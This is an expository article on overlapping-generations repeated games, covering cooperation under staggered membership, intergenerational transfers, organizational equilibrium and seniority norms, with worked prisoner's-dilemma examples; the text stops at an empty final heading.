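# Overlapping-generations games: cooperation among players who join and leave a lasting community

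## Players who come and go in a game that does not end

An overlapping-generations game is a repeated game with no final period, played by people who each take part for a limited time and then give up their place to a successor. Players are replaced at different times, so at any moment some have most of their time ahead of them while others are about to leave.

Paul Samuelson introduced overlapping generations into economics in 1958. Economists have since applied the idea to old-age pensions, regulators' dealings with firms, and relations between old and young members of a political party (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998, *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*). Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, give the example of an organization with a fixed retirement age, where employees of different ages work side by side.

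The main question about such games is whether selfish players can keep cooperating. The last-period problem gives reason for doubt: every player has a last period, when threats about the future have no force because the player has no future in the game to lose. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that this need not prevent cooperation, because belonging to an organization of infinite duration changes the incentives of people with finite lives and leads them to cooperate more than a static model would predict. To see how much this goes against the usual reasoning, it helps to begin with a game in which nobody is ever replaced.

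### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. So two selfish players who meet once both defect and earn 0, although they could have earned 2 each by cooperating. A one-period game like this one is called the *stage game* of the repeated game in which players play it again and again.

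The same two people now play ten rounds, knowing that there will be ten and seeing what happened in every earlier round. Both defect in every round, even though someone who cheats in round 3 would seem to risk seven rounds of retaliation. In round 10 both defect regardless of what has gone before, because no rounds follow. Both know this in round 9, so they know that nothing they do then can change round 10, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to the first round. Each player ends with 0, where steady cooperation would have brought 20. This reasoning is called backward induction, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds.

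The players don't even need to know the exact length of the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* credits the philosopher Gregory Kavka with observing that a commonly known upper bound is enough. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second, and who will live less than a thousand years, cannot do business with one customer more than 10¹² times. Both of them can work out this limit, and the induction can start from there.

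Backward induction is plainly wrong as a description of how shopkeepers behave. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, and to remain certain even after a long run of cooperation that no rational player should have produced. A slight chance that the partner will not defect throughout can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in long games of fixed length behave much like people in games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds. Backward induction therefore predicts early play poorly but does better near the end, which is the part that matters for a player about to retire.

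An endless game escapes the argument because there is no last round to reason back from. Suppose the two players stay forever, and each values a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now (δ is the discount factor). They adopt a *trigger strategy*: cooperate until someone breaks the agreement, then stop. If the stop is permanent, the strategy is "grim". Under a grim trigger, continued cooperation is worth

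2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

while cheating brings 3 once and 0 ever after. Cooperation is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. One can equally read δ as the probability that there will be another round. On that reading the game may stop at any time, but no date exists by which it must have stopped, and the agreement holds as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three.

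However, an endless game is neither strictly necessary for cooperation nor always enough, because what matters is whether players still have enough to lose. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, point out that if the stage game has several equilibria with different payoffs, players in a long but finite game can use the better ones near the end to reward good behaviour. (The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this does not help there.) They also construct an endless prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation fails. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per period, and the discount factor declines over time towards one half, so in the far future an unending stream of 2s is worth only slightly more than 4. If a lone defector gets 5, cheating is always the better choice after some date, and cooperation before that date unravels as well. If the lone defector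 gets 4, cooperation is possible provided the decline is slow enough.

### Seats, overlaps and lifetimes

Kim and Morooka set out the overlapping-generations game in a convenient standard form. There are n seats, and in every period the n people who occupy them play the stage game. Each player stays for nT periods. Every T periods one seat changes hands, in rotation, so the same n people face one another for T periods at a stretch. Such a stretch is an *overlap*. The d-th full-term occupant of seat i enters at the start of period

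(d − 1)nT + (i − 1)T + 1

and retires at the end of period dnT + (i − 1)T. The founders in seats 2 to n are the exception: they are already partway through their careers when the game opens and serve shorter terms.

With two seats and overlaps of five periods, each full career lasts ten periods:

| Periods | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 | Ann | Ann | Cara | Cara |
| Seat 2 | a founder | Ben | Ben | Dan |

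Players who enter in the same period form a *cohort*. Here each cohort has one member, though in a larger community it might have hundreds. In period 10, her last, Ann has no future payoffs to lose, but Ben has five more periods to play. When Ben leaves in period 15, Cara still has periods ahead of her. Some player always does, so the backward induction of the previous section has no final period to start from.

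The even spacing is a simplifying assumption. *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) lets the overlaps differ in length. In Benoît and Krishna's version, the members of each generation enter at short intervals and then play together for a long time before the first of them retires.

A player's payoff for the whole game is the average over that player's own career, with later periods discounted:

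Uᵢ = [u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + … + δᴸ⁻¹u_L] / [1 + δ + δ² + … + δᴸ⁻¹], where L = nT

and u₁, u₂ and so on are the payoffs in the first period of the career, the second, and so on. With δ = 1 this is a simple average. Someone who earns 2 in the first period of a two-period career and 3 in the second has an average of 2.5 without discounting and about 2.47 with δ = 0.9. Whatever happens after retirement counts for nothing.

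In the benchmark case, everyone observes every action, and newcomers also know the full record from before they arrived. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to each possible history (a(1), a(2), …, a(t − 1)), where a(s) lists what all the players did in period s. This assumes that newcomers know a lot, and some models assume a little less. Kim and Morooka, for instance, let players coordinate through a public lottery at the start of each period, but a player sees only the draws that take place after entry.

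Cooperation in this game depends on players entering at different times. Xu and Potters (2018), in *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations*, compared organizations that replace one member per period and organizations that replace both members at once. If Ann and Ben arrived and left together, their ten periods would be the same as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and both would defect from the start. Their successors could not punish them for it, because they would arrive only after Ann and Ben had collected their last payoffs.

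In a different case, each player lives for a single period and is then replaced by a successor. A selfish player has no later payoff to protect, and so always chooses the action with the highest payoff today. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2006), in *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games*, instead assume *dynastic preferences*, under which players count the payoffs of successors in the same role as well as their own. Each generation then has the same preferences as an infinitely lived player. An ordinary overlapping-generations game does not assume this concern for successors, so cooperation has to come from self-interest over a limited career.

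### Equilibrium, minmax and the folk theorem

A stage game consists of players 1 to n, with a set of actions Aᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ(a) for each player i, where a lists everyone's actions. The list a₋ᵢ contains the actions of everyone except i. A list a is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player gains by changing only their own action: uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative bᵢ.

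For repeated games this test is too lenient. Suppose one player always defects. The other could adopt the rule "defect, but start cooperating if my partner cooperates in round 15." The partner never does, so the silly part of the rule costs nothing, and the pair of strategies passes as a Nash equilibrium. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* must hold up after every history, including histories that the strategies themselves would never produce. In symbols, a set of strategies σ qualifies if

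Uᵢ(σ | h) ≥ Uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | h)

for every player i, every history h and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ, where Uᵢ(· | h) is the payoff from h onwards. This matters most for threats. After someone has cheated, the others must actually want to carry out the punishment, or nobody has reason to fear it.

How bad can a punishment be? The *minmax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

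mᵢ = min over a₋ᵢ of [max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)].

In the prisoner's dilemma above it is 0, because the worst the partner can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect as well.

A payoff combination is *feasible* if players can reach it by some mixture of the outcomes in the stage game. A *folk theorem* is a result showing that equilibria can achieve, at least approximately, every feasible combination in which each player gets more than the minmax payoff. (The name comes from the first such result, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it.) In the standard version, for players who stay forever, for any feasible v with vᵢ > mᵢ for every i, there is some δ* < 1 such that whenever δ > δ*, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists with average payoffs v.

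The general version of the theorem requires enough variety in the payoffs different players can get. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, explains that holding one player down to the minmax level may hurt the punishers, who then need a reward of their own. If a punisher and the culprit have identical payoffs, it is impossible to reward one without rewarding the other. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case because mutual defection is already an equilibrium and gives everyone the minmax payoff.

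A folk theorem identifies the outcomes that players can sustain, but it doesn't predict that they will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two permanent and very patient players can sustain a payoff of 2 each. They can also sustain permanent defection, or a mix of mutual cooperation and one-sided exploitation in which one player averages nearly 8/3 and the other barely more than 0. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a counterpart for players who come and go, provided that their lives and overlaps are long enough.

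### Two running examples

The *transfer game* is the one that Offerman and colleagues used in their laboratory, with a structure they took from a 1975 pension game by Peter Hammond. Players form an endless line. The first makes no choice. Each later player chooses exactly once, either to give (A) or to keep (B), knowing what all the earlier players chose. A player's payoff depends on that choice and on the successor's:

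| | Successor gives (A) | Successor keeps (B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives (A)** | 50 | 15 |
| **Player keeps (B)** | 70 | 30 |

The first player receives 50 if the second gives and 30 if the second keeps. The players are like workers who support the previous generation in its old age and then hope for the same treatment. If everyone gives, everyone gets 50, and if everyone keeps, everyone gets 30. Whatever the successor does, a player gets 20 or 15 more by keeping. The person who benefits from a gift has already made their only choice and can do nothing in return. The experimenters could not run an endless line of players in a laboratory, so they added another player with 90 percent probability after each choice. The participants therefore did not know who would be last.

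The *staggered prisoner's dilemma* uses the payoffs of the first table: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for the exploited partner. Its two seats change hands at different times, as with Ann, Ben and Cara. Players make choices until they leave, so Ann can gain 1 by defecting in period 10. Ben expects this, and loses 1 if he cooperates with her anyway. In the transfer game, a player chooses only while young and then waits to be paid, so he faces no such temptation at the end.

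### What has to be settled

Keeping such a community cooperative means settling three questions. One is what motivates a player who is about to leave. Either departing players must still have something to lose at the end, or the others must tolerate their defection and ensure that it does not undermine earlier cooperation.

What newcomers know also matters. A threat to punish Ben for cheating in period 10 depends on Cara, who takes over Ann's seat in period 11 and would not have seen him cheat. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, assume that entrants have no direct memory of events before their tenure.

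Newcomers may not go along with an agreement they had no part in making. In both examples, universal defection is also an equilibrium, so a player who expects the others to defect does best to defect too. Hammond thought it reasonable to assume that players would recognize their interest and settle on the cooperative equilibrium. Offerman and colleagues observed that most authors had only shown that such an equilibrium exists, and regarded whether people would actually play it as an empirical question.

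## Transfers from the young to the old

In Samuelson's 1958 model, everyone would gain if each cohort supported the one before it in old age, but no market brings this about. In the simplest version, people live for two periods. They have food when young, but it spoils before the next period, and they have none when old. Old people have nothing to trade for the young people's food and will die before they could repay a loan. Young people would give up some food now in exchange for food in old age, but the people who will have food then have not been born yet. So each cohort eats everything while young and goes hungry when old.

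Suppose each young person has one unit of food, and eating c units in a period is worth √c. Eating everything in youth makes a lifetime worth √1 + √0 = 1. If every young person instead gives half a unit to an old person, each lifetime is worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. The people who are old when the custom begins also gain, since they receive half a unit without having given anything. Nobody loses, but this depends on the line of cohorts never ending, because a final cohort would give half a unit and get nothing back.

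Economists normally expect competitive markets to use up gains of this kind, a result known as the first welfare theorem. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (Dognini, 2025) lists the theorem's failure among the main differences between overlapping-generations economies and standard ones. The theorem fails only when people have no good way to carry wealth forward, so a durable asset that pays a dividend, such as land, prevents the failure.

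Samuelson (1958) asked whether workers could "bribe other men to support them in their retirement years". According to Banyár (2014), in *A modern nyugdíjrendszer kialakulásának két története*, Samuelson argued that an economy with neither money nor storage has no market solution to consumption in old age, so the cohorts need a social contract, which modern social insurance embodies. Money is the alternative to such a contract, since the young can sell food for tokens and spend them when old. Many people treat Samuelson's paper as the theoretical basis of pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners.

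This kind of social contract is odd because one side has to do its part before the other side has been born. A selfish cohort has no obvious reason to honour a promise that other people made on its behalf.

### Why selfish players might keep giving

Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, raised the possibility that the young support the old out of "cooperative egoism" rather than altruism, because those who don't give will not receive support themselves. Offerman and colleagues describe Hammond's result as an efficient pension scheme that players sustain with trigger strategies. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, likens Hammond's equilibria to his own, in which only the person who failed to give receives nothing.

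In the transfer game, a player who gives gets 50 if the successor also gives and 15 if the successor keeps. A player who keeps gets 70 or 30 in the same two cases. If the successor's choice is fixed, a player gets more by keeping, so a solution has to make that choice depend on the record.

Under the grim rule, a player gives if every earlier player gave, and otherwise keeps. When every earlier player has given, a player who also gives gets 50, because the successor will give too. If the player keeps instead, the successor will also keep and the player gets 30, so giving is better by 20.

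Now suppose that someone has already kept. Everyone from then on will keep, whatever the current player does, so keeping earns 30 and giving earns 15. The current player therefore prefers to carry out the punishment, which makes the threat credible. Subgame perfection requires both halves of the argument.

The random ending in Offerman and colleagues' version has little effect on the incentives. The game has a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each player's choice, in which case that player gets a fixed 40. With a clean record, giving is therefore worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 on average, against 31 for keeping. After a defection, keeping is worth 31 and giving 17.5. But if players knew in advance who would be last, backward induction would rule out giving.

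These calculations assume that players are sure what their successors will do. Suppose a player is certain that the successor will punish keeping, but thinks a gift will be rewarded only with probability q. Giving is then worth 15 + 35q on average and keeping is worth 30, so giving is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Doubt about the punishment matters as much. If there is a one in five chance that the successor would give even to someone who kept, keeping is worth 38, and q has to be above about 66 percent. If that chance is one in two, keeping is worth 50, the same as giving with a guaranteed reward.

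### Punishing the right person

The grim rule is very harsh because if one player keeps, perhaps by mistake, every later player loses 20. Tit-for-tat, in which each player gives if their predecessor gave and keeps if their predecessor kept, seems like a sensible way to soften it.

If everyone has given so far, tit-for-tat works, because giving earns 50 and keeping earns 30, as before. But if Eva keeps, tit-for-tat requires Finn, who is next, to keep too. His successor Gita will copy whatever he does, so he gets 30 if he keeps and 50 if he gives. Finn would lose 20 by punishing Eva, so he won't do it, and Eva has no reason to fear him. Tit-for-tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the transfer game but not a subgame-perfect one.

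The flaw is that Gita treats Finn's justified keeping the same way as Eva's unjustified keeping. Offerman and colleagues discuss a fix called the "defector-detector" principle, under which a player keeps from a defector but doesn't punish someone for having punished a defector. In its full form, a player counts the consecutive keeps just before their own turn, then keeps if the number is odd and gives otherwise. Finn sees one keep, Eva's, so he keeps, and Gita sees two, so she gives. Finn ends up with 70, Eva with 30, and the players after Gita go back to giving.

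This table compares the three rules. The last two columns are for a player in Finn's position, just after the first keep.

| Rule | Clean record: follow the rule | Clean record: break it | After one keep: follow the rule | After one keep: break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 50 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 30 | 30 | **50** |
| Defector-detector | 50 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

After a longer run of keeps, a player under the defector-detector rule faces the same choice as with a clean record if the number of keeps is even, and the same choice as Finn if it is odd.

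Rangel uses a slightly stricter rule, under which giving to a defector is also an offence. If Finn forgave Eva, Gita would keep, and Finn would get 15. Under either rule, the punishment lasts for one turn and falls on one person. Rangel proves that, in his model, one-turn punishments can sustain any path that players can sustain in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Sustaining giving requires players to know about past choices. To judge Finn, Gita has to know what Eva did, and to judge Eva, she has to know what happened before Eva. The history she needs may span many generations. Bhaskar showed that if players see only a fixed number of recent choices, no pure-strategy equilibrium sustains giving.

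### Goods passed forward

Children need support too, and unlike the old, they have not had a working life in which to save. Rangel distinguishes *backward* intergenerational goods, such as pensions and care for elderly parents, from *forward* ones, such as schooling, basic research and a clean environment.

The incentives to fund pensions and education differ because a successor can withhold a pension from someone who didn't contribute, but nobody can take back an education someone has already received. A middle-aged person also gains nothing from schools built for children not yet born. If selfish cohorts decide only about forward goods, such as education, they invest nothing.

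Rangel's solution is to tie the two together. In his model people live for three periods, and in middle age they decide how much to spend on the old (b) and how much to invest for later cohorts (f). They then receive support in old age only if they did both. Write w for lifetime wealth, V for the value of private consumption and B for the value of support in old age. Selfish cohorts can keep up a constant pair (b, f) exactly when

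V(w − b − f) + B(b) ≥ V(w) + B(0).

The left side is what a cohort gets by cooperating, and the right side is what it would get by spending everything on itself and going without support later. Earlier cohorts' investments are already in place in both cases, so they cancel out.

With w = 1 and square roots for both V and B, the condition becomes √(1 − b − f) + √b ≥ 1, which rearranges to

f ≤ 2(√b − b).

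If the old receive no support, b = 0 and investment must be zero. If each cohort gives the old a quarter of its wealth, it can be induced to invest up to half of its wealth in the future, which leaves a quarter for itself. If it gives the old half, the limit on investment drops to about 0.41 of its wealth, because the extra support takes up resources without adding as much to what a defector would lose.

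This formula doesn't include the investment's value to those who receive it. So a cheap project with modest benefits can be easier to sustain than an expensive one that would do far more good, and players can even sustain wasteful overinvestment. In Rangel's example, laws on air pollution, which bring benefits soon, have better prospects than action against global warming, where most of the benefits go to people who haven't been born yet.

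It also follows that guaranteeing pensions can hurt the young. Suppose the law requires every cohort to give the old at least 10% of its wealth. A defector is now sure of a payoff of √0.9 + √0.1, about 1.26, instead of 1. Because defectors have less to lose, the most that a cohort can be induced to invest falls from 50% of its wealth to 20%. If the law guarantees 50%, which is the best level of support when there are no forward goods, the maximum falls to zero. If the law instead requires each cohort to invest at least 10%, defection becomes less attractive and the maximum rises from 50% to 55%.

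The argument becomes more fragile when Rangel adds voting. In this version people live for nine decades: two as children, five as workers and two in retirement. Seven age groups vote, so a majority takes four. Retired people always vote for pensions, and younger workers vote against them because their contributions outweigh their benefits. People approaching retirement decide the outcome, and they vote for pensions because they expect to lose their own if the system lapses.

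Forward investment is harder to pass because the oldest group has no later pension to lose and always votes against it. If the pension system is worth keeping for everyone from the sixth decade on, pensions get four votes but investment gets at most three. Rangel points out that investment passes if older people are twice as likely to vote, so an ageing electorate can be good for future generations. He also cites Henning Bohn's calculations, which found that US social security had a positive value for voters at or above the median age. By Rangel's arithmetic, that is enough to sustain pensions but, with equal turnout, not enough to sustain investment as well.

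Rangel doubts that voters link social security with the environment, since public debate doesn't seem to connect the two. The link is more convincing in families, because parents can see that how they treat their children may affect how the children treat them later. However, the same model also allows for families that look after the old but neglect the young, and for families that neglect both.

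### The temptation to start afresh

All these arrangements rely on people treating the past as binding. Under the grim rule, if Eva has kept, Finn faces a future in which everybody keeps, and he can expect 30. But he might reason that what Eva did is in the past. Finn and everyone after him face exactly the same game as the founders did, so they could adopt the founders' agreement again, starting today. If Gita goes along with this, Finn gets 50 instead of 30, and so does everyone after him.

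But if Eva foresees this, she knows she can keep and still receive a gift, which gets her 70. Every other player can work this out too, so nobody gives.

In a paper first circulated in 2000, Edward Prescott and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull developed an equilibrium concept for this problem, which they called *organizational equilibrium*. They argued that an arrangement is believable only if it leaves no later cohort worse off than the founders, because a later cohort in the same position would not accept less.

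A second temptation is to let someone else start the custom. People who expect their successors to start it anyway do better to give nothing and wait. Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, explain that Prescott and Ríos-Rull dealt with this implicitly, by assuming that the people who were old at the start had done whatever was best for themselves when young, which in Samuelson's setting means giving nothing.

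In the transfer game, only universal keeping meets these requirements. A player earns 50 if everyone gives, but 70 by keeping and letting the successor start the custom of giving.

If people can choose the size of their gifts, more is possible. Take the food example again, in which giving half is worth 1.41 to every cohort. The custom can't start at a half, because a cohort that gave nothing and waited for its successors to start would get √1 + √0.5, or 1.71. To remove the temptation, the first gift has to be small enough that waiting for it is worth no more than 1.41. This requires 1 + √x ≤ √2, so the first gift x can be at most about 0.17. Each later gift then has to be just large enough to bring the previous cohort up to 1.41:

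| Cohort | Gives when young | Receives when old | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old at the start | 0 | 0.17 | 1.41 |
| First to give | 0.17 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.41 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Fourth | 0.34 | 0.36 | 1.41 |

The tenth cohort to give hands over about 0.42, and the gifts slowly approach 0.5. Not everyone can have a lifetime value above 1.41, because the gifts would have to grow until the young had nothing left to give.

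No special punishment is necessary here. If a cohort gives nothing, its successors start again at 0.17, and the defectors get 1 + √0.17, or 1.41, the same as if they had taken part. Those who start again also get 1.41, so they have no reason to resent restarting or to prefer an earlier place in the line.

The outcome is much better than no gifts, but it isn't the best possible. Giving a half from the beginning, instead of starting slowly, would raise the lifetime value of those who were old at the start from 1.41 to 1.71 and leave every giving cohort with the same 1.41.

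### When the past leaves something behind

Real cohorts may inherit factories, debts or a damaged climate as well as a record of who gave, and then it makes little sense to demand that everyone be equally well off. Bassetto and colleagues extend organizational equilibrium to such cases by separating the value of what a decision maker inherits from the value of the choices made from then on, and they apply the fairness test only to the choices. Nobody should prefer an earlier place in the sequence of choices, and the first decision maker should not gain by waiting for the next one to begin. Among the paths that meet both conditions, they select the one that is best for the first decision maker.

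In the main example, the cohorts are one person's successive selves. Each self puts extra weight on the present, so it would like later selves to save more than it is willing to save itself. With the example's parameter values, a person who can't commit saves about 36 percent of output in every period. In the organizational equilibrium that gives later selves the most capital, saving starts at about 37 percent and rises towards 38.3 percent, just below the 38.4 percent that the first self would impose on all later selves if it could.

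The differences in this example are small, but the gradual rise is interesting. Bassetto and colleagues interpret it as institutions earning goodwill over time. A later version of the work, *Institution Building without Commitment* (Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull, 2024), uses the theory to explain the slow emergence of climate policies.

### Can one cohort wipe the record clean?

One reply to the restart objection is that history can select the equilibrium. Finn can't restart the custom on his own. Under the grim rule, he gets 15 if he gives and Gita still goes by the record. He should give only if he thinks there is at least a three-in-seven chance that she will go along with him, and her decision depends on what she expects from the player after her. If everybody takes Eva's choice as a sign that the custom is over, it will end even though they would all prefer to keep it.

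That reply is correct, but it makes the grim rule depend on people being unable to agree on something that would benefit all of them. Finn and every player after him would gain 20 from starting again, so it would be surprising if no one ever managed to arrange it.

The defector-detector rule resists proposals for a fresh start much better. After Eva keeps, Finn is due to keep and then receive a gift, for a total of 70. A fresh start would give him only 50, so he has no reason to propose one. Hugo, who arrives later when everyone is giving again, would like to keep and have the custom begin with his successor, which would earn him 70. But the successor would do better to refuse, because treating Hugo as an ordinary defector and keeping earns 70, while accepting his story and giving earns 50.

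Theorists have formalized both views of who can set the past aside. Under *reconsideration proofness*, which Narayana Kocherlakota proposed in 1996, each player can switch present and future play to the equilibrium they like best, so an arrangement lasts only if it is worth the same after every history. The defector-detector rule fails this test because Finn gets 70 and others get 50. Under *revision proofness*, which Geir Asheim introduced in 1997, a player can change the plan only if the change also benefits all future players. The rule passes this test because Finn would block any change that took away his 70.

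The choice between the two matters a great deal. Bassetto and colleagues report a result by Laurence Ales and Christopher Sleet that, in a version of the saving problem with linear preferences, every subgame-perfect path that is better than the no-commitment outcome is revision-proof. Bassetto and colleagues side with the stricter view that each decision maker can act alone. Rangel declines to narrow down the set of equilibria at all, arguing that game theory has not yet given a fully satisfactory reason to do so.

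The two views also imply different ways for support for the old to begin. A pension scheme can start at full size, with a windfall for those already old, if the record binds later cohorts, but it has to start small and grow if any cohort can start again.

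## Organizations whose members are replaced one at a time

Unlike players in the transfer game, employees and party members keep making choices until they leave, so they face the full last-period problem. They may still work hard in the kind of organization Cremer studied, because their work today affects how hard their colleagues, including some who haven't joined yet, will work for them later. The staggered prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that one can calculate exactly how much cooperation is possible.

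### Solving the staggered prisoner's dilemma

The shortest careers last two periods. One seat changes hands every period, so there is always one young member and one old one. The old member will defect whatever happens, since cooperating lowers their payoff by 1 and nobody can reward them afterwards. (An outsider who paid pensions or bonuses could change this.) The agreement therefore requires only the young member to cooperate. If a young member ever defects, everybody defects from then on.

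A member who keeps to the agreement earns −1 when young and 3 when old, a total of 2, compared with 0 if everyone always defects. A member who defects when young gets 0 instead of −1, but the next newcomer then defects too, so the member gets 0 instead of 3 when old. With a discount factor δ, the young cooperate as long as −1 + 3δ ≥ 0, or δ ≥ 1/3, the same threshold as for two permanent players with a grim trigger. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply once everyone else defects.

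The young build a good record by cooperating with the old member who is exploiting them. That member's gratitude is worth nothing to them, but the record wins them the cooperation of the next newcomer, provided the newcomer knows about it.

Longer careers waste less. Suppose members stay for four periods, with a replacement every two. A member now defects only in the fourth period, when the partner is in the second period of their own career and cooperates anyway. In all other periods both cooperate. A career brings 2, −1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. This table gives the payoffs from each point in a career onwards, without discounting:

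| Period of career | Partner's period | Keep to the agreement | Cheat | Lost by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Third | 2 − 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | Fourth | −1 + 2 + 3 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | First | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth | Second | 3 | The agreement already allows defection | |

Without discounting, nobody gains by cheating. The member in the third period has the least to lose, because only one good period remains. With discounting, the newcomer has the weakest reason to cooperate, because they will be exploited in the next period and must wait longer for the rewards. Members in their second and third periods still cooperate if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3, but a newcomer needs a δ of about 0.65.

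The same plan works for any length of career. If each overlap lasts L periods, a career lasts 2L. A member earns 3 in the final period, −1 in the period when the older partner retires, and 2 in each of the other 2L − 2 periods. The average is

[2(2L − 2) − 1 + 3] / 2L = (4L − 2) / 2L = 2 − 1/L.

For two-period careers this gives 1, and for four-period careers 1.5. Ann and Ben, whose careers last ten periods, would average 1.8, and members with hundred-period careers would average 1.98. Without discounting, no equilibrium gives members a higher average. Every L periods a member retires and always defects in their last period, so the pair can earn at most 2 between them in that period instead of 4. As L grows, the average loss becomes negligible, in line with Kandori's much more general folk theorem.

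If both members joined and left together, cooperation would unravel as in the ten-round game, because a retiring member would have no partner with a career still ahead. Under staggered replacement, the retiring member receives 3 from a partner who has half a career left. In the laboratory, however, Xu and Potters found at best weak support for the prediction that staggering helps.

### Why newcomers may get the hardest jobs

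Cremer applied the theory to careers and showed that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks. The four-period example illustrates why. Suppose an unpleasant one-off job lowers the payoff of whoever does it by 2.5, and members treat a refusal as a breach of the agreement. Someone in the first or second period will do the job, because they would lose 3 or 4 from a breach. Someone in the third period would lose only 2 and so will refuse, and someone about to retire has no reason to do the job.

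In *Working and Shirking*, Dickson and Shepsle ask how long members should have to work before they can rest. Their examples are tribes that organize their own defence, where young men fight and elders don't, and political parties, where junior legislators do the "donkey work" while senior ones claim the credit. No contract or court enforces either arrangement.

In one example of the model, a group has eleven members, each at a different stage of an eleven-period career. In each period a member either works or shirks. A member who works loses c and produces a benefit of 1 for each of the eleven members, including the worker. If c is between 1 and 11, each member would rather shirk, but everyone is better off if all work than if nobody does.

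A *seniority* norm requires members to work for their first k periods and lets them rest afterwards. If anyone breaks it, all work stops for good. With k members working at any time, everyone receives k in every period, so a whole career is worth

11k − ck = k(11 − c).

More work is better for everyone over a full career, but nobody will work in their last period, so each member works at most ten periods.

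If c is less than k, members come out ahead even while working, and they are most tempted to shirk in their last working period, when the fewest good periods remain. Dickson and Shepsle credit Cremer with the first proof that norms of this kind are sustainable. If c is more than k, work is a net loss, and members are most tempted to shirk at the start, when all the losses lie ahead.

Every norm of up to ten working periods is an equilibrium if c is at most 10.1. If c is 10.5, only norms of one or two periods are equilibria. A career is then worth 0.5k, while a newcomer who shirks at once gets k − 1 from one period of the others' work before cooperation ends. With k = 3, the newcomer would get 1.5 by obeying the norm and 2 by breaking it.

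Some groups also exempt the very young. Dickson and Shepsle call this a *dependency* norm, and they call mid-career breaks a *sabbatical* norm. Sabbaticals need better record-keeping, since everyone has to know whether an idle member is on leave or shirking.

For every equilibrium dependency norm, there is an equilibrium seniority norm that gives everyone a better career. Suppose c is 4 and members rest for two periods, work for eight and rest for one. A career is then worth 8 × 7 = 56. If the two youngest members also work, it is worth 10 × 7 = 70. But this assumes that members give up the same amount by working at every age. Boys may be poor warriors and more useful minding animals, and new legislators may need to secure their districts first.

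### What members vote for

Members halfway through their careers may not prefer the seniority norm that is best over a whole career, because they care only about the periods they have left. Suppose c is 8.5. Someone in the third period has nine periods left, including the current one, so one more working period in the norm brings them 9 in benefits for 8.5 of work. Someone in the fourth period would get only 8 for the same work, so they would prefer a norm of three working periods, which would let them stop immediately while the three newest members kept working.

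| Period of career | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred number of working periods | 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The newest and the oldest members always prefer the same norm. Newcomers want the norm that is best over a whole career, and the oldest want everyone else to work as much as possible. Members in between may want the obligation to work to end just before their own age.

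In this example the majority chooses eight working periods. That norm beats ten by seven votes to four, and it beats both seven and nine by six votes to five. A career is then worth 20 instead of the 25 it would be worth with ten working periods, so every future member is worse off. If work costs only 4, eight of the eleven members prefer the ten-period norm and it wins. A higher cost of work can therefore reduce cooperation by changing how members vote, even when the longer norm would still be an equilibrium.

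Dickson and Shepsle suggest that norms which win majority votes are more likely to last, because a majority would want to renegotiate any other. But if members can renegotiate norms, they can also renegotiate punishments. After one member has shirked, all eleven would gain by going back to the eight-period norm, so they would again be tempted to start afresh.

Dickson and Shepsle leave renegotiation out of the model and concede that their grim punishment is implausible. Real groups usually punish the offender. A tribe may banish a warrior who avoids fighting, and a party may deny good committee seats to a legislator who endorses an opponent. Punishing one person while the rest continue to cooperate is more plausible, but the group has to know who shirked.

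### When effort is hidden

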